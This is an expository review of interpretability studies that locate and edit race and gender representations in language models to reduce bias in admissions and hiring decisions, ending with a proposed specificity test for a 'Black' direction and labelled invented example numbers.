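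In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) looked for race subspaces in two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No" to invented applicants for 20 universities or 40 jobs. Each admissions profile gave a grade average, the number of clubs and recommendation letters, and a first name that suggested a race. The study used 100 names for each of four groups.

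To measure bias, Nguyen and Tan gave each profile names from all four groups, counted "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, and took the standard deviation of the four decisions. The BiasScore is the average over all profiles, times 100. It is 0 if the name never matters and 50 if every profile succeeds with names from exactly two groups. Gemma scored 13.54 in admissions, where it accepted 62% of White and 49.75% of Black applicants. Llama favoured different groups. It scored 26.79 in hiring, where it accepted 83% of Asian and 50% of White applicants.

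Instructions to be fair did not help. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its admissions score to 19.60, and several other instructions made it reject nearly everyone.

Nguyen and Tan then used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace from its effect on the output:

1. Pair two profiles, such as a target named Scott and a source named Deandre, with different qualifications.
2. Put the source's name into the target's profile, run the model, and record the answer. This is the answer that the intervention should produce.
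3. Run the original target, but replace the part of its activation that lies in a candidate subspace with the same part from the source.
4. Compare the answer with the one from step 2, adjust the subspace to reduce the error, and repeat with many pairs.
5. Test the finished subspace on new pairs and count how often the two answers agree.

The researchers repeated the search at every layer and at several tokens. The best results came from the last token of the prompt, where Gemma's answers agreed 85% of the time in admissions (layer 10) and 84% in hiring (layer 12). Llama's answers agreed at most 74% of the time.

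If the qualifications in step 1 didn't differ, the search could succeed by copying the source's "Yes" or "No". For every university in Gemma's admissions task, replacing only the subspace worked better than replacing the whole activation, so the subspace probably leaves out much of the information about qualifications.

The search doesn't isolate race, because step 2 changes the whole name. The subspace can therefore include anything about a name that affects the decision, such as how common it is, how many tokens it has or the person's gender. Many of the Asian names are two words, such as "Li Wei", while the other names are single words. The Black names include "Queen" and "Essence", which are also ordinary English words. The subspace is also large, with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of Llama's 3,072. "What names contribute to this decision" would be a safer label than "race".

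### Reducing bias with the subspace

To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan either removed the part of each activation that lies in the subspace or replaced it with its average over many applicants.

| Model and task | Change | BiasScore | All applicants accepted | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | None | 13.54 | 55.4% | 49.75% | 62.00% |
| Gemma, admissions | Subspace averaged | 5.75 | 60.4% | 62.75% | 57.50% |
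| Gemma, admissions | Subspace removed | 2.60 | 62.9% | 63.75% | 62.25% |
| Gemma, admissions | Random subspace removed | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma, hiring | None | 8.55 | 64.4% | 62.00% | 69.50% |
| Gemma, hiring | Subspace averaged | 5.31 | 66.7% | 67.50% | 66.00% |
| Gemma, hiring | Subspace removed | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama, hiring | None | 26.79 | 69.4% | 65.75% | 50.00% |
| Llama, hiring | Subspace averaged | 37.84 | 56.9% | 68.75% | 84.50% |

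Averaging reduced Gemma's bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring, though in admissions it also reversed the order of Black and White applicants. In Llama it reduced bias by 33% in admissions but increased it in hiring. The scores of 0.00 are not successes, because a model that rejects everyone treats all groups equally.

The random subspace is a weak placebo for the averaging results because the researchers removed it instead of averaging it, and removing a subspace disturbs the activations much more. A closer comparison would be to run the same search on pairs of names from one racial group and average the resulting subspace.

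Nguyen and Tan also applied subspaces from one setting to another. The table shows the results for Gemma alongside the better of their two baselines. Changes in acceptance are in percentage points.

| Subspace learned from | Applied to | BiasScore before | After averaging | Change in acceptance | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.25 | 3.95, +5.69 (random subspace removed) |
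| Profile in sentences | Profile as a list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.19 | 6.52, +23.00 (random subspace removed) |
| Race implied by name | Race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.50 | 5.05, +16.19 (whole activation averaged) |

They count only the transfer from admissions to hiring as a success, and even there, removing a random subspace worked nearly as well. In the transfer from sentences to lists, Gemma rejected almost everyone after the intervention. The reverse transfer worked better (10.94 to 6.44). None of Llama's subspaces reduced bias usefully in a new setting.

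The failure on profiles that state race directly matters most for judging the label. When the profile said "They are also White" instead of giving a name, Gemma accepted only 18.75% of White applicants, compared with 57% of Black ones, so the bias had reversed. A subspace that represented race in general should have helped with both kinds of profile, but with stated race this one did hardly better than averaging the entire activation.

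### Moving activations to a neutral midpoint

Karvonen and Marks had more success applying race and gender directions to new texts. The models they tested, with 12 to 27 billion parameters, seemed fair in simple tests, but adding a company's name, location and culture to the prompt created gaps between groups. Mistral Small's preference for Black applicants rose from 2% to 11%, despite instructions against bias.

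The researchers moved each activation v to the midpoint between the two groups along a direction u:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, with b = ½(r_A·u + r_B·u),

where r_A and r_B are the groups' average activations. If the averages along u are 40 and 44 (invented numbers), this moves a typical activation by about 2, whereas ablation moves it by about 42. The difference matters in practice, because ablation left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

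The midpoint edit kept differences in interview rates below 2.5% in every setting. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, and in settings without bias the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. The edit is therefore unlikely to have worked by damaging the models.

Karvonen and Marks provide less evidence about what each direction means. They edited race and gender together, at every layer and every token, so the results do not isolate the effect of the race direction. Their main comparison was with anti-bias instructions, not a placebo direction. They also say the edit does not necessarily erase the concepts of race and gender. We don't know whether their directions transferred better because of the larger models, the simpler method or the edits at every layer.

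### Removing bias but keeping recognition

If a direction represents a group, removing it should make the model worse at recognising the group. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether bias can be removed without making recognition worse. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or occupations and asked it to write a race or gender after each. They used the names to measure recognition, since the name lists supply a correct answer, and the occupations to measure stereotyping, since an occupation such as "janitor" has no correct race.

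Their bias score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's labels for an occupation and an even split:

KL = Σ_c P(c) log (P(c)/R(c)),

where P(c) is the share of answers with label c and R(c) is the share in an even split. The reported values imply base-2 logarithms, so for four races the score runs from 0 for an even split to 2 if the model always gives the same label.

Shan and Mueller selected 100 sparse autoencoder features per layer in two ways, by attribution and by correlation. Attribution estimates how much the probability of the answer would change if a feature's activation were set to zero. Correlation measures how closely a feature's activation follows the presence of a group. The two methods can select very different features. For example, a feature that helps the model write any label would have high attribution but no correlation with a particular group. A feature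 that responds to Black names but has no effect on the answer would have high correlation and low attribution.

| Race features set to zero | Accuracy on names | Racial bias for occupations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Attribution, from the name task | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Correlation, from the name task | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Selected by both methods, from the name task | 95.1% | 1.784 |
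| Attribution, from the occupation task | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Correlation, from the occupation task | 81.1% | 1.011 |

Removing the attribution features from the name task reduced racial bias by 34% and lowered recognition by only 2 percentage points. For gender, the same approach reduced bias by 6% and slightly improved recognition. Removing correlation features for race increased bias and, in one case, also damaged recognition. A feature can therefore correlate strongly with a group without causing stereotypes about it.

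The pattern was different when the model assigned education levels to occupations. Here, divergence was measured from official US statistics instead of an even split. Removing attribution features raised it from 1.692 to 2.969, and removing correlation features lowered it to 1.172. Without the attribution features, the model defaulted to "Bachelor" for many occupations, including every teacher.

Shan and Mueller describe five of the most influential race and gender features, which respond to things like dates, numbers, technical terms and computer code rather than anything that looks demographic. They suggest that the model associates formal language with competence, and competence with certain groups. A simpler possibility is that these features help the model produce a list in the required format. Disturbing them could then spread the labels more evenly, which would count as less bias.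 Names would be less affected than occupations because a name gives the model stronger evidence for one answer.

Two further results cast doubt on the labels "race" and "gender" for these features. When the model had to write the label before the item instead of after it, every race ablation lowered recognition and increased bias. On Winogender, a test in which a pronoun can contradict an occupational stereotype, ablating gender features raised accuracy on the hard cases from about 70% to 78–80% with all four selection methods. Ablating equally active random features would show how much of this improvement depends on the selection.

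### Asking people which features matter

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a person decided which features to remove. The researchers trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. They identified the autoencoder features that most affected each classifier, 67 in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B. After looking at the texts that activated each feature and the tokens it promoted, they judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to the profession and set them to zero.

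The table shows accuracy on balanced biographies, which include male nurses and female professors. The gender column shows how well the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession, Pythia | Gender, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
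| Judged features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Judged features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |

This is stronger evidence than a fall in a bias score alone, because the classifier became better at its intended task while its dependence on gender almost disappeared. The dependence did not return even after retraining on the same biased biographies. The classifier never has to write a gendered word, so the features must have done more than make "she" or "he" more likely in the answer.

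The result still concerns the removed features as a set. The judges asked whether each feature was relevant to the profession, not whether it represented a person's gender, a pronoun or a stereotyped trait. Features of all three kinds would fail that test and be removed together, which is enough to correct a classifier but not to label a single direction.

### Pathways the model does not normally use

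An intervention can produce the expected answer through a mechanism that is inactive in ordinary use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we take a run with x = 1 and replace its activation along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the value from a run with x = 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the model gives for x = 5. The intervention works even though v excludes the third unit, because the difference in the first unit between the two runs activates the second.

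A "race" direction could work the same way. One part might distinguish Black from White names without affecting anything, while another part could change hiring decisions but never varies with the name. Replacing activations along the sum of the two parts would change the decision, even if neither part normally affects it.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a store and John then hands some milk to someone. The right answer is Mary, the name that has appeared only once. Replacing the activation along one direction inside an MLP closed 46.7% of the gap between the scores for the two names, although replacing the MLP's entire activation did not help. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output reduced the effect to 13.5%. The same check reduced the effect of a direction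 in the residual stream only from 140.7% to 127.5%, so the researchers consider that location less prone to the problem.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the check can reject a correct direction. In the small network, they split the direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which cannot affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which can. Using only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would classify the correct direction as an illusion. This result depends on leaving the second part shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5, but the same procedure also gives 5 for the misleading direction v, so the check with rescaling cannot distinguish the two directions in this network.

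Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half the gap matters because several parts of a model often contribute to one answer. The two groups disagree partly about whether a direction has to change the answer or only move the scores.

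Later work supports the general warning. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and constructed examples in which these unnatural activations trigger hidden pathways while the output still fits the hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) added such pathways to models so that researchers can test whether detection methods find them. Nguyen and Tan's race subspaces are in the residual stream, which reduces the risk. But their search rewards any subspace that produces the right answer, whatever the mechanism, so comparing the changed activations with natural ones would be a useful check.

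### When steering is unreliable

Steering results can also mislead because they vary between texts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat towards 36 behaviours. The vectors worked on average, but about a third of answers moved in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training texts pointed in similar directions, and when the activations from the two sides of the pairs overlapped less along the vector. Researchers can check both before steering with a demographic direction, and should report how many answers move in the wrong direction as well as the average effect.

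Different directions can also steer a model towards the same behaviour. Braun computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they performed about equally well overall. Two researchers could therefore each steer successfully with a "Black" direction even if their vectors were nearly perpendicular. The sign of a direction needs testing too, because *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a direction that separates two groups well can push the model towards the opposite behaviour.

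The choice of control also matters. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors for a task with other vectors of equal length. In Llama, the correct vector had an effect of 0.824, and the four control vectors had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the correct vector had an effect of 0.544 and a random vector had an effect of 0.175, but three control vectors with some structure had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. If the random vector had been the only control, the effect in Qwen would have seemed specific to the task.

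*SteerCheck* (2026) instead uses a comparison direction made by the same procedure but with randomised signs. For paired texts, this means randomly swapping the two group labels within each pair. *SteerCheck* also checks how much of the original direction remains in the comparison direction. If 7 of 10 pairs keep their sign, the comparison direction retains (7 − 3)/10 = 40% of what the pairs share. Using equal numbers of each sign avoids this overlap.

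### A specificity test for a "Black" direction

A specificity test measures whether a direction affects statements about race more than other statements. For a "Black" direction, the researcher can write many questions of four kinds, each with two answers that are about equally likely before the intervention:

- **Race:** "Someone is filling in a census form. Which box do they tick?" (African American or European American)
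- **Colour:** "A car is parked outside. What is it closest to in colour?" (coal or snow)
- **Place:** "A letter has arrived from abroad. Where is it from?" (Nigeria or Norway)
- **Unrelated:** "The office has planned a meeting. What day is it?" (Monday or Friday)

The model answers with the letter A or B, and the researcher swaps the order of the answer options in half the questions, so a direction cannot succeed just by promoting "black" or one of the letters. The researcher adds the direction only at the tokens before the options, so that it does not change how the model represents them.

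The effect is the average change in the difference between the raw scores of the two answers in brackets (first minus second). For unrelated questions, where neither answer fits the label, it is the average absolute change in this difference. The placebo has the same length as the other directions and comes from the same texts with randomised signs. All numbers in this table are invented.

| Direction added | Race | Colour | Place | Unrelated |
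|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Direction 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Direction 3 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Direction 4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Placebo | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each of the four directions raises the probability of "African American" on race questions from 50% to 86%, but only Direction 1 is specific to race. Direction 2 affects colour questions almost as much, so it may represent the word "black" or a mixture of its senses. Direction 3 affects questions about places most, which suggests that it represents Africa and influences the race questions by association. Direction 4 affects every type of question, so its effect on race is not evidence for the label. Comparison with the placebo alone would not have revealed these problems with Directions 2, 3 and 4.

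The researcher should repeat the steering test at several strengths, because a direction that changes only the intended answers at low strength may disrupt others at high strength. Ablation should be tested on different questions, whose answers are stated in the text, such as "The man is African American" or "The car is as dark as coal". If the direction represents the group, removing it should lower accuracy on the questions about race and barely change accuracy on the questions about color. If steering is specific but ablation has no effect, the direction can influence the model's answers, but the model may not depend on it, perhaps because it also represents race elsewhere.

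Researchers can apply the same comparison to a real decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that adding the "Black" direction lowers an applicant's score for "Yes" by 0.9. The researcher also adds a colour direction and a direction for African countries, each at the same length. If the colour direction lowers the score by 0.1 and the country direction lowers it by 0.8, the model may be responding mainly to the applicant's apparent national origin. The researcher could then repeat the test with text stating that every applicant was born in Ohio, to see whether the "Black" direction still lowers the score when the text rules out a foreign origin.
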